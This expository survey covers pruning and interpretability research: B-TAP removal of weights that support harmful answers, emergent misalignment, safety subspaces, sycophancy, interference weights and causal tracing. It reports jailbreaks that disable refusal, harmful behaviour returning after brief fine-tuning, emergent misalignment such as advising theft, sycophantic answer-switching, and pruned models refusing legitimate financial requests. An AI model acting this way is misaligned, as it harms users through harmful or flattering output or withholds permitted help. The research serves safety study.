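Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that the pruning removed the largest neurons, which encoded the names and their positions, but the method they describe removes the neurons with the smallest incoming weights. Their attention measurements do support the simpler claim that losing neurons corrupted the attention heads' input. If so, the circuit needed some of the small neurons, and removing them repeated the mistake in the example of the two weights, which was to judge importance by size. Retraining, which the older pruning methods relied on, might have repaired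 the damage.

The same pruned models also did badly at a second task with a known circuit, in which the model must complete "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. This task relies mostly on MLP layers. Removing the smallest 30% of neurons cut accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing the smallest 30% of heads cut it to 66.1%.

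## Weights that support harmful responses

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a first-order pruning score to study how language models write harmful answers, such as malware or hate speech.

Developers use alignment training to teach chat models to refuse harmful requests, but many known attacks, called jailbreaks, get past these refusals. Orgad and colleagues wanted to know what happens after refusal fails. If writing harmful answers depends on only a few weights (sparse dependence), and ordinary tasks don't need those weights (separability), then deleting them should leave a model that cannot comply even when it does not refuse.

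### Two scores for every weight

Their method, B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning), uses two sets of examples. One set pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, which the researchers obtained from a copy of the same model with its safeguards disabled. The loss $L$ on such a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the harmful answer. Each weight $w$ gets the score

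$$I(w) = w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

averaged over 412 examples. This is SNIP's first-order score with its sign kept, so deleting the weight should change the loss by about $-I$. A negative score means that the deletion would raise the loss and make the harmful answer less likely, so the weight supports harmful answers. A weight with a positive score holds them back. (Datta and colleagues use the same quantity with the opposite sign.)

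The other set consists of 412 ordinary instructions and answers from a public dataset, without any safety-related prompts. Here the method takes the absolute value of the score, because a weight that strongly affects ordinary answers in either direction deserves protection. B-TAP then sets to zero the weights in the set difference

$$S(p,q) = S_{\text{harm}}(q)\setminus S_{\text{ordinary}}(p),$$

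where $S_{\text{harm}}(q)$ is the fraction $q$ of weights that most strongly support harmful answers, and $S_{\text{ordinary}}(p)$ is the fraction $p$ that matter most for ordinary ones.

Four invented weights show why the method needs both the sign and the second dataset:

| Weight | Value | Slope on harmful answers | Score | Slope on ordinary answers | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
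| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B | 2 | −0.3 | −0.60 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| C | −1 | −0.5 | +0.50 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| D | 3 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Suppose the method marks the two weights that most strongly support harmful answers and protects the one weight that matters most for ordinary answers. It marks A and B, protects B, and deletes only A. Deleting A should raise the loss on harmful answers by 0.40, making them about a third less likely. Without the second dataset, the method would also have deleted B and damaged ordinary answers. If it had ignored the signs, it would have marked B and C, protected B, and deleted C, making harmful answers more likely.

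The researchers chose $p$ and $q$ by trying many settings on 100 further harmful requests. Among the settings that made the model nearly harmless, they kept the one with the best accuracy on trivia questions. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, this setting marked the top 0.004% of weights and protected the top 0.07%. B-TAP deletes only the marked weights that aren't protected, which came to about 0.001% of a model's weights or less. So most of the weights that scored highest on harmful answers in Llama also scored highly on ordinary ones.

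### What the deletions change

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion, all trained to follow instructions. The test requests came from a separate dataset and covered adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. A classifier scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for full and specific help. The researchers tested the models under eight jailbreaks. The hardest condition combined two of these and left the model unable to refuse.

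Deleting 0.0005–0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model of 8 billion) sharply reduced harmfulness in all three models. On requests from the dataset that had supplied the scoring examples, the best settings cut harmfulness by 92–97% in the hardest condition and lowered trivia accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The effect was smaller on the separate test requests, where the pruned models still gave some harmful answers. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Under five other jailbreaks, harmfulness fell by between 32% and more than 99%.

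Pruned models usually refuse harmful requests if they are able to refuse. Without that ability, they often respond with repetitive or incoherent text, although they answer trivia questions as coherently as before.

Orgad and colleagues also ran 17 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Most scores changed little. Trivia accuracy, for example, fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen model. Instruction-following scores fell most. The pruned models also tended to refuse harmless requests, especially on subjects close to those that models learn to refuse. The intact Llama model refused 2% of requests for legitimate financial advice, and the pruned one refused 70%. The smaller Qwen model still fully answered most of these requests after pruning, but it now apologised first in 73% of cases.

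Three controls help interpret these results. In the first, the researchers deleted random weights, matching the original deletions in weight size and in the number taken from each matrix. Neither harmfulness nor benchmark scores changed. This rules out the number of deletions as the cause, but the test is easy to pass because most individual weights in a large model have little effect.

In a second, more demanding control, the researchers kept the top-scoring weights and deleted the ones ranked just below them. Harmfulness fell, but by less than when they deleted the top-scoring weights, and the difference was largest in the hardest condition and in the Qwen models. So the ranking is informative, but there is no sharp boundary between the selected weights and those ranked just below them.

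For the third control, they applied B-TAP to factual knowledge, scoring the weights on each model's answers to 1,000 trivia questions. In all three models, factual accuracy and harmfulness now fell roughly in proportion. B-TAP therefore cannot remove every ability selectively. But harmful answers depend on facts, and the classifier gives higher scores to specific information, so a loss of factual recall should lower harmfulness anyway. An ability that harmful answers do not depend on would have made a clearer comparison.

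### Shared between harms and spread over layers

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different categories of harmful response, such as malware and hate speech, depend on separate sets of weights. They scored weights on one category and tested the pruned model on another, after removing every request that belonged to both. For example, a request for malware that steals personal data was not used to select weights for a test on privacy violations.

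Transfer was strong between almost all pairs of harm categories. For example, deleting the weights that supported malware also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights selected for different categories also overlapped with each other, but their overlap with the weights for trivia questions was close to zero.

The weights are few but spread across many layers. The researchers searched for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which deleting the selected weights worked as well as deleting them everywhere. For the weights behind refusal, five to seven layers (11–16% of the model) were enough. For the weights behind harmful answers, Llama needed 16 of its 32 layers, and in the Qwen models no run of up to half the layers was enough. Ablating one layer at a time could easily miss a set like this.

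### How separability grows during training

OLMo 3 is a family of open models with published checkpoints from successive stages of training. Orgad and colleagues pruned six checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight model and recorded the largest drop in harmfulness they could get while losing at most 10 percentage points of trivia accuracy. They tested the checkpoints with one jailbreak, then also disabled refusal in the later ones.

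| Checkpoint | Cut in harmfulness | Cut with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, pruning seems to work largely by strengthening refusal, because most of its effect disappears when refusal is disabled. Once the model has also been trained to prefer the better of two answers, through direct preference optimisation, the effect persists even with refusal disabled. The researchers conclude that alignment training first teaches the model to refuse and later concentrates the support for harmful answers in fewer, more separable weights.

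Other models mostly fit this account. Within the same limit on lost accuracy, pruning cut harmfulness by 57% in the base version of Llama and by 95% in the aligned version. Harmfulness was already about as separable in the base versions of Qwen as in the aligned ones, but those base versions also refused or gave warnings fairly often, so their training data probably included examples of refusal. With refusal disabled, pruning cut harmfulness by only 40% in a Mistral model that had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training.

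These results don't isolate alignment as the cause, because each OLMo checkpoint has also had more training of every kind than the one before. Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment is still needed. Model size also matters. In the Qwen family, they could not separate harmful answers from general ability in the model with 1.5 billion weights, and they could do so in the 7-billion-weight model only with a significant loss of general ability.

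### Writing harmful text and recognising it

A model that cannot write malware might still be able to explain why malware is dangerous. Orgad and colleagues tested whether the pruned models could refuse a harmful request, explain what is wrong with it, and classify requests as harmful or not.

At first the pruned models refused even to explain or classify, but once the researchers got past these refusals, most of the ability was intact. In Llama, harmfulness fell from 0.55 to 0.04, while the average rating of its explanations fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5. The pruned Llama still recognised practically every harmful request, but it also labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. In the smaller Qwen model, the average rating of explanations fell more, from 5.0 to 3.9.

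Deleting weights that support refusal had the opposite effect, making the model refuse less while it still wrote harmful answers fluently. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as better evidence for separate mechanisms than a single loss, which might only show that one task is more fragile. In Llama, however, the researchers could not remove the ability to classify requests without also destroying trivia accuracy and coherence.

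B-TAP does not erase what the model knows about harmful subjects. When the researchers fine-tuned the pruned models on a small set of harmful examples, much of the harmful behaviour returned, though not all, and some of the new answers had the format of a harmful answer without any usable content. Such quick relearning suggests that the underlying knowledge had survived. This is one reason other researchers try to confine hazardous knowledge to chosen weights during training.

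The researchers also say that the weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful responses. If you keep only these weights and set all the others to zero, the model stops working, because a harmful answer also requires grammar, facts and everything else in ordinary text. The weights are also only partly necessary, given how much harmfulness remained in the hardest test. They are better described as a distinct part that a much larger mechanism depends on than as the "distinct mechanism" of the paper's title.

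### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow subject can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. For instance, when a user complains about their husband, a model trained on bad medical advice may suggest stealing from him.

Orgad and colleagues tested whether this spread also depends on a few weights. For each of three datasets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and collected its answers to 1,000 other prompts from the dataset. They used those answers as the target behaviour for B-TAP, pruned the original model, and then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data.

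Pruning reduced emergent misalignment for every model and dataset. The pruned models still learned to give the narrow bad advice just as well, so the deletions did not simply block learning. In most cases, weights found with one dataset also reduced the misalignment caused by another when they were pruned. Deleting random weights did not reduce misalignment, and deleting the weights behind harmful answers did so only occasionally. Pruning sometimes harmed other abilities. For example, the smaller Qwen model became significantly worse at coding after pruning based on the extreme-sports data.

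Other studies find shared structure in attention heads and in directions in the residual stream. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads by their role in emergent misalignment, and three of the top five positions recur in every fine-tuned model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies a few directions in the residual stream. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment to 0%, and adding them to an untouched model produced it. Removing them from the weight gradients had no effect. So directions that control a behaviour when added to or removed from the activations can still be useless for editing the weights.

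Emergent misalignment may also be less general than these experiments suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and that stopping fine-tuning early usually avoided it.

### Does safety have its own subspace?

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the separability of harmful answers. It examines the assumption, behind several proposed defences, that alignment training changes the weights along a few special directions and that developers can keep a model safe by controlling how later training moves the weights along them. A subspace is the set of all combinations of such directions.

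Their main test works as follows:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's. The difference is the alignment update.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each matrix changed most. The top $k$ directions form the candidate safety subspace.
3. Fine-tune the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful answers.
4. Keep only the part of this new update that lies inside the candidate subspace, and measure maths accuracy and harmfulness.

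Restricting updates to the subspace helped preserve the effects of both harmful training and maths training. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should have preserved the effect of harmful training much better. The table shows results for a Llama model with 1 billion weights when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions. Harmfulness scores range from 1 to 5.

| Update applied | Maths accuracy after maths training | Harmfulness after harmful training |
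|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 13% | 2.80 |
| Top directions of the alignment update | 21% | 3.29 |
| Randomly chosen directions of the alignment update | 16% | 3.11 |
| Directions of a random matrix | 17% | 3.05 |
| Whole update | 36% | 4.07 |

The top directions strongly affect whatever the model is learning. Ponkshe and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned on maths problems mixed with harmful examples and then removed the part of the update inside the subspace, which lowered both harmfulness and maths accuracy. They also compared updates directly and found that the harmful update overlapped more with the maths update than with the alignment update. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap more than other pairs, since one builds safety and the other undoes it. These patterns held across five models of 1 to 7 billion weights, and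 no layer they tested individually separated safety from learning.

The two studies' results can both be true because they test different things. Ponkshe and colleagues examined changes to the weights and chose directions by how much alignment training had moved the weights along them, but large changes aren't necessarily the ones that matter for safety. Orgad and colleagues examined the existing weights and chose them by their effect on harmful answers.

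The two studies also test different units. Setting a fixed list of weights to zero is a linear projection, so B-TAP also removes a linear subspace. But the projections of Ponkshe and colleagues treat every column of a matrix alike, so they cannot remove one weight and spare the rest of its row. Such a test would not detect tens of thousands of scattered weights. The behaviours differ as well, since one study concerns safety under further training and the other concerns the ability to write harmful text.

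Model size may also explain some of the disagreement. Three of the five models in the subspace study were Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights or fewer, the range in which Orgad and colleagues found little or no easy separability. A harder result to reconcile is that safety was still entangled with learning when Ponkshe and colleagues repeated their tests on a model they had made safe with direct preference optimisation, the stage at which OLMo became separable. However, that model had only 1 billion weights, and neither study ran the other's test.

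*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) gives another reason to question the choice of units. It assumes that each activation is a sum of a few concepts, and it studies sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to recover those concepts. Under this assumption, it proves that a search among the recovered concepts can locate the safety subspace with arbitrarily small error, while a search in the original coordinates always leaves some error. The proof applies to real networks only if their activations have this form.

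The negative result from Ponkshe and colleagues still holds for the defences they had in mind. Filtering updates by the main directions of alignment training reduces usefulness about as much as it improves safety. They do not dispute that a single direction in a model's activations can control refusal, but they object to treating such a direction as a fixed location for safety that survives further training.

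### The same method applied to sycophancy

Factual sycophancy is a model's tendency to give up a correct answer because the user seems to believe something else. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, 2026) used B-TAP to find the weights that support it in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They scored weights on 512 examples in which the model had given in to a user's wrong suggestion or unfounded doubt, protected the weights needed for ordinary answers, and deleted 1,000 weights from each model.

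On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, Llama changed its answer 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Random deletions had almost no effect. The reduction also held for new wordings and for other kinds of pressure. When a user pushed back after Llama had answered, it gave in 48.6% of the time, down from 84.7%. Scores on general benchmarks stayed close to their original levels.

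This behaviour looks separable by the standard of the harmful-response experiments, but Shapira and colleagues found that pruning also made both models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, which ordinary benchmarks don't test. When a reliable source gave Llama the right answer to a question it had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 2.86, compared with 6.14 before pruning. That is a loss of about 53%, while the effect of users' wrong suggestions fell by only about 35%, from 5.59 to 3.63. The balance was better in Qwen, where the effect of correct information from reliable sources fell by about 25% and that of users' wrong suggestions by 42%.

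The protected examples contained no corrections of this kind, so the selection did not guard against the damage. How reliable a claim of separability is therefore depends on which other behaviours someone has checked. The financial questions exposed a similar gap in the benchmarks for harmful responses.

Shapira and colleagues also selected a separate set of weights using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. In Llama, 39% of these weights were also in the set selected for sycophancy, and in Qwen 30%. Weights selected for factual recall had an overlap of only about 1% with the sycophancy weights. When the researchers repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, the overlap between the sycophancy sets averaged 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so part of each set depended on the examples used.

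## A one-layer transformer with its connections scored

B-TAP picks out entries of a model's weight matrices, and a single entry rarely has a meaning anyone can state. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote a small transformer so that most of its connections join two things a person can name, such as the input token "IN" and the output token "E". They then scored all 331 million connections. They hoped that only a small fraction would matter, so that a researcher could work out the model's behaviour on any text by reading its connections, much as one reads a computer program.

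### Virtual weights

The model has one attention layer with four heads, followed by one MLP layer with 1,024 neurons. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, it processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time, and it has 2.9 million weights. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. They left out the normalisation layers that rescale the residual stream in most transformers, so many paths through the model consist only of matrix multiplication.

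The residual stream is a vector of 256 numbers. Each input token adds its own vector to the stream. Each possible next token also has a vector of the same size, and the dot product of that vector with the stream is the token's score, or logit. So "IN" directly adds the dot product of their two vectors to the logit of "E", and this amount is the same wherever "IN" occurs. The amount is a virtual weight, which is the direct effect of one unit on another, found by multiplying the matrices between them.

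The MLP layer is harder to treat this way, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe as a wider layer that imitates an MLP layer while keeping few of its own units active:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

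Its training minimises the squared difference between $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ and the MLP layer's output, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations $z(x)$. Each unit, called a feature, reads one direction in the residual stream (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and writes another (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The dot product of a token's vector with the direction a feature reads is again a virtual weight. For one feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the largest of these weights were for tokens such as "kowski", "owsky" and "zyk". They could infer from the weights alone that the feature responds to Polish surnames.

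The transcoder for the one-layer model has 4,096 features, each of which outputs zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. The transcoder only approximates the MLP layer, so Turner and colleagues add the remaining error back to the logits and do not score it. With this correction, the rewritten model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

The rewritten model has 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), 4,096 features and 4,096 outputs. The virtual weights between them fall into six families:

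| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input → output, direct | 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 21 million |
| Input → feature, direct | 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 21 million |
| Feature → output | 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 17 million |
| Input → output, through one of four heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 84 million |
| Input → feature, through one of four heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 ≈ 84 million |
| Input → input, setting how much a head attends from one to the other | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 ≈ 105 million |

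The total is about 331 million, over a hundred times the number of weights in the original. The rewritten version has a separate entry for every pair of units, whereas in the original all these connections share the same 256 dimensions.

### Why "IN" points to "utions"

This sharing produces connections that make no sense. In a residual stream two numbers wide, the output tokens "E", "T" and "utions" might have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). If "E" and "T" often follow "IN" in the training data, and "IN" adds (1, 1) to the stream, its virtual weight to each of them is 1, as it should be. But its virtual weight to "utions" is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, the largest of the three. A different vector for "IN" wouldn't help, because any vector that raises both "E" and "T" also raises "utions". Some other part of the network has to cancel the effect.

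In the real model, 4,096 outputs share 256 dimensions. Once training has set a token's connections to 256 outputs with independent vectors, those connections determine the other 3,840. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) named this weight superposition, because when features share dimensions, the weights between them have to share dimensions too. Turner and colleagues call the unwanted results interference weights, meaning connections between interpretable units that pass through the narrow residual stream and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

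Earlier evidence came from toy networks with a known right answer. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two copies of a small network from different random seeds. The connections that the task required were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a second toy network, which compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

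A language model has no known right answer to compare with, but sometimes the training data are enough. This model's training data include some academic titles in capitals, and it learned to complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The logit of each possible next token is the sum of three contributions. The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention layer to "ely", and the MLP layer to "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three give it a fairly high score, though none scores it highest.

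The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. So whenever this connection changes the model's prediction, it makes the prediction worse. If training could have set each virtual weight separately, making this one large would not have lowered the loss. As far as Turner and colleagues know, this is the first such connection anyone has demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

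### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score a connection in two ways. Effectiveness is how far the connection moves the model's output probabilities in any direction. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they ablate the connection, so it is negative if the loss falls.

They define effectiveness as an estimate of the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the connection. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and its unit here is the nat, the same unit as the model's loss. The estimate is

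$$\mathrm{fisher}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[a^{\mathsf T}Fa\right],\qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf T}.$$

Here $w$ is the virtual weight, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over positions $x$ in the text. At each position, $p$ lists the model's probabilities for the next token, and $a$ lists the amount that the connection adds to each token's logit. $\mathrm{Var}_p(a)$ is the variance of those amounts, with each token weighted by its probability. The variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, used to write the same variance as a matrix product; $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

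For a connection to a single output $j$, only one entry of $a$ is nonzero, and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{fisher}(w) = \tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. For an input token, $s$ is 1 where the token is present and 0 elsewhere. This is the ½$hw^2$ of Optimal Brain Damage, with the average in place of the curvature $h$. A large weight can still score low if its source is rare or if its target is never plausible when the source is present.

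The invented three-output network shows how a connection's score differs from its size. Suppose the rest of the network pushes "utions" down, so that the final probabilities after "IN" are 0.60 for "E", 0.39 for "T" and 0.01 for "utions". In the data, "E" follows 60% of the time and "T" 40%. At these positions, the connection to "E" has an effectiveness of ½ × 1² × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.12, and the connection to "utions" has an effectiveness of ½ × 1.4² × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01.

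| Output | Virtual weight | Predicted probability | True frequency | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "E" | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.120 | +0.123 |
| "T" | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.119 | +0.117 |
| "utions" | 1.4 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 | −0.008 |

The largest weight has about a twelfth of the effect of the others, and deleting it would slightly improve the predictions. The two scores are nearly equal for "E" because its predicted probability equals its true frequency. If every prediction were exactly right, the rise in loss from removing a connection would equal the KL divergence, which cannot be negative. So a connection can be harmful on average only if the model's predictions are imperfect.

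In the real model, the connection from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible endings in capitals.

Connections to features need a different calculation. If a connection keeps a feature off, the feature's activation is zero, and a linear estimate would miss the connection's effect. Turner and colleagues instead recompute the activation without the connection, so the score also covers inhibition. For the connections that set attention, they had to use further approximations, such as treating repeated uses of the same token as independent.

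One pass over about 537 million tokens is enough to compute the effectiveness of every connection. Helpfulness takes little compute to measure for connections to outputs, but a lot for the rest. Even the sign of a connection's helpfulness is hard to determine, because a typical connection helps on some tokens and hurts on others. For most of the analysis, Turner and colleagues therefore measured helpfulness only on random samples of connections, using a billion tokens.

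### Large, effective and helpful connections

A feature's largest weights are sometimes helpful connections. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, they make the bytes that begin Chinese characters and the full stop used in East Asian writing more likely, which helps the model. Another feature responds to the ends of French and other European words, yet its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves those connections down the list, although some harmful connections remain among the helpful ones near the top.

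A third feature is active at line breaks within blocks of declarations in program code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but positions also reach the feature through the attention layer, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. Someone who read only the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position. The weight from the line-break token itself is positive but small.

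The connections with the highest effectiveness and helpfulness come from the line-break token and from other whitespace tokens. The weights from the other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. These connections and the attention layer together explain the feature's behaviour. Attention gives the feature a similar push at line breaks and at other whitespace, based on nearby code such as "public" or a closing bracket. The negative weights cancel that push at the other whitespace, which is the main reason the feature picks out line breaks.

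To see how common these patterns are, Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 connections, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness in all six families. Ineffective connections had almost no helpfulness, as expected. Moderately effective connections were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training evidently corrects large errors but leaves many small ones.

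The effectiveness of connections from "IN" to the outputs varies over ten orders of magnitude without a gap, so there is no natural boundary between connections that matter and connections that don't.

### How many connections can go

Turner and colleagues removed connections in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text the model had not seen. The full model's loss on this text is 3.38 nats.

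| Connections removed | Connections left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.01 nats increases perplexity by about 1%, and a rise of 0.07 by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every level. It also did worse within each family, except among the negative weights from features to outputs.

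Most connections are therefore dispensable on ordinary text, but even after 85% are removed, about 17 times as many remain as the original model had weights. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the connections, roughly the number of weights in the original model, the model's predictions became much worse. This pruning also doesn't make the original network smaller. A virtual weight is a product of matrices, so editing the original weights can't remove one virtual weight without changing others.

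Like the score in Optimal Brain Damage, both scores are averages over the training data, so they could miss a connection that matters only on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. If so, a description without the interference weights would leave out those failures. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore most such weights, but say this needs serious scrutiny.

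Perhaps effectiveness is a poor way to choose connections. To find out how much a better score could achieve, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen connections. On average, 47.6% were helpful and about 13% had no effect. The remaining 40% or so were only slightly harmful, and the sample's total helpfulness was about 13 times its total harm. Many measurements were too uncertain to tell whether the connection helped or harmed. Even so, tens of percent were clearly helpful, which amounts to tens of millions of connections in a one-layer model.

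Keeping every helpful connection is a strict requirement, since many of them do almost nothing. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping the most helpful 2.43% of connections (about 8 million) would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% (about 45 million) would preserve 99%. Eight million is less than three times the size of the original model, which might be worthwhile if each connection were easy to understand. But finding those 8 million would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million. The estimate also assumes that the effects of removing connections are additive, because it sums the effects of removing them one at a time.

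In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), Arora, Acharya and colleagues object to tests on single weights for this reason. They rebuilt Olah and colleagues' toy network with 128 features and learned scores for all 16,384 virtual weights together. At each training step, their method draws a random number $k$, mostly keeps the $k$ connections with the highest scores, and adjusts all the scores to reduce the loss. The toy network could then reach a lower loss with only its top-scoring connections than with all of them. Scores based on size or on how often two units are active together did much worse. The comparison did not include effectiveness, but Turner and colleagues report that it closely resembles one of the scores that did worse. The toy network imitates a function designed to have few connections, so success there is weak evidence that a trained language model has an equally sparse description.

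### The choice of units

Turner and colleagues mostly blame their units. They suspect that no other score would do much better, because helpfulness measures a connection's importance about as directly as possible, and by that measure too, tens of percent of the connections are useful. Pruning by effectiveness can already reduce the connections to a similar share before the loss gets worse. Of the five assumptions, sparse dependence may be failing here because unit alignment fails.

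They give the example of tokens that end words, which lead to tokens that begin new ones. If there were a thousand of each, this rule would take a million direct connections, all of them helpful. With an extra unit for "a word has just ended", the same predictions would take only two thousand connections, one from each ending to the unit and one from the unit to each beginning. Several of the existing transcoder features also still respond to unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably do too.

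But better units would not necessarily remove interference. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is spurious even though it joins two tokens, whose meaning nobody has to guess. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between learned weight components, which other researchers extract from the weight matrices. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether such components separate interference from intended connections in a network where the interference is known.

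Effectiveness is also limited mathematically because it treats the effect of a weight as quadratic around the trained model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that a neural network's loss is generally not quadratic near a minimum. Their coefficient $\lambda$ describes how the volume of weight settings with loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does. In the simplest case, the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. The coefficient is 1 for the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ and ¼ for $w_1^2w_2^4$. Every second derivative of $w_1^2w_2^4$ is zero at the origin, so a quadratic score there would be zero for both weights. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) adapted the measure to individual attention heads in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*.

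Turner and colleagues do not claim that their scores capture this geometry. The problem affects their pruning results less, because they measured the actual loss after each removal. A poor approximation could have led them to remove the wrong connections, but it could not have made them underestimate the damage.

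## Facts in language models: locating them and editing them

Recalling a single fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, is a much narrower behaviour than predicting ordinary text, so it might depend on far fewer weights. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues note in *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) that research on knowledge editing assumes locality. In 2022, researchers located facts in a model and then rewrote them, which seemed to support this assumption. A year later, another group found that the locations did not predict where rewriting would work.

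### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record its activations at every token and layer.
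2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses some of the information about which landmark the prompt concerns, and usually gets the city wrong.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but overwrite one internal state, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation then proceeds without interference.

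If restoring one state brings back "Seattle", that state carries information that the noise had destroyed. These probabilities are invented:

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 |
| Corrupted | 0.05 |
| Corrupted, middle-layer state at the end of "Needle" restored | 0.45 |
| Corrupted, middle-layer state at "in" restored | 0.06 |

The noise causes a drop of 0.85. Restoring the state at the end of "Needle" recovers 0.40, or 47% of the drop, and restoring the state at "in" recovers almost nothing.

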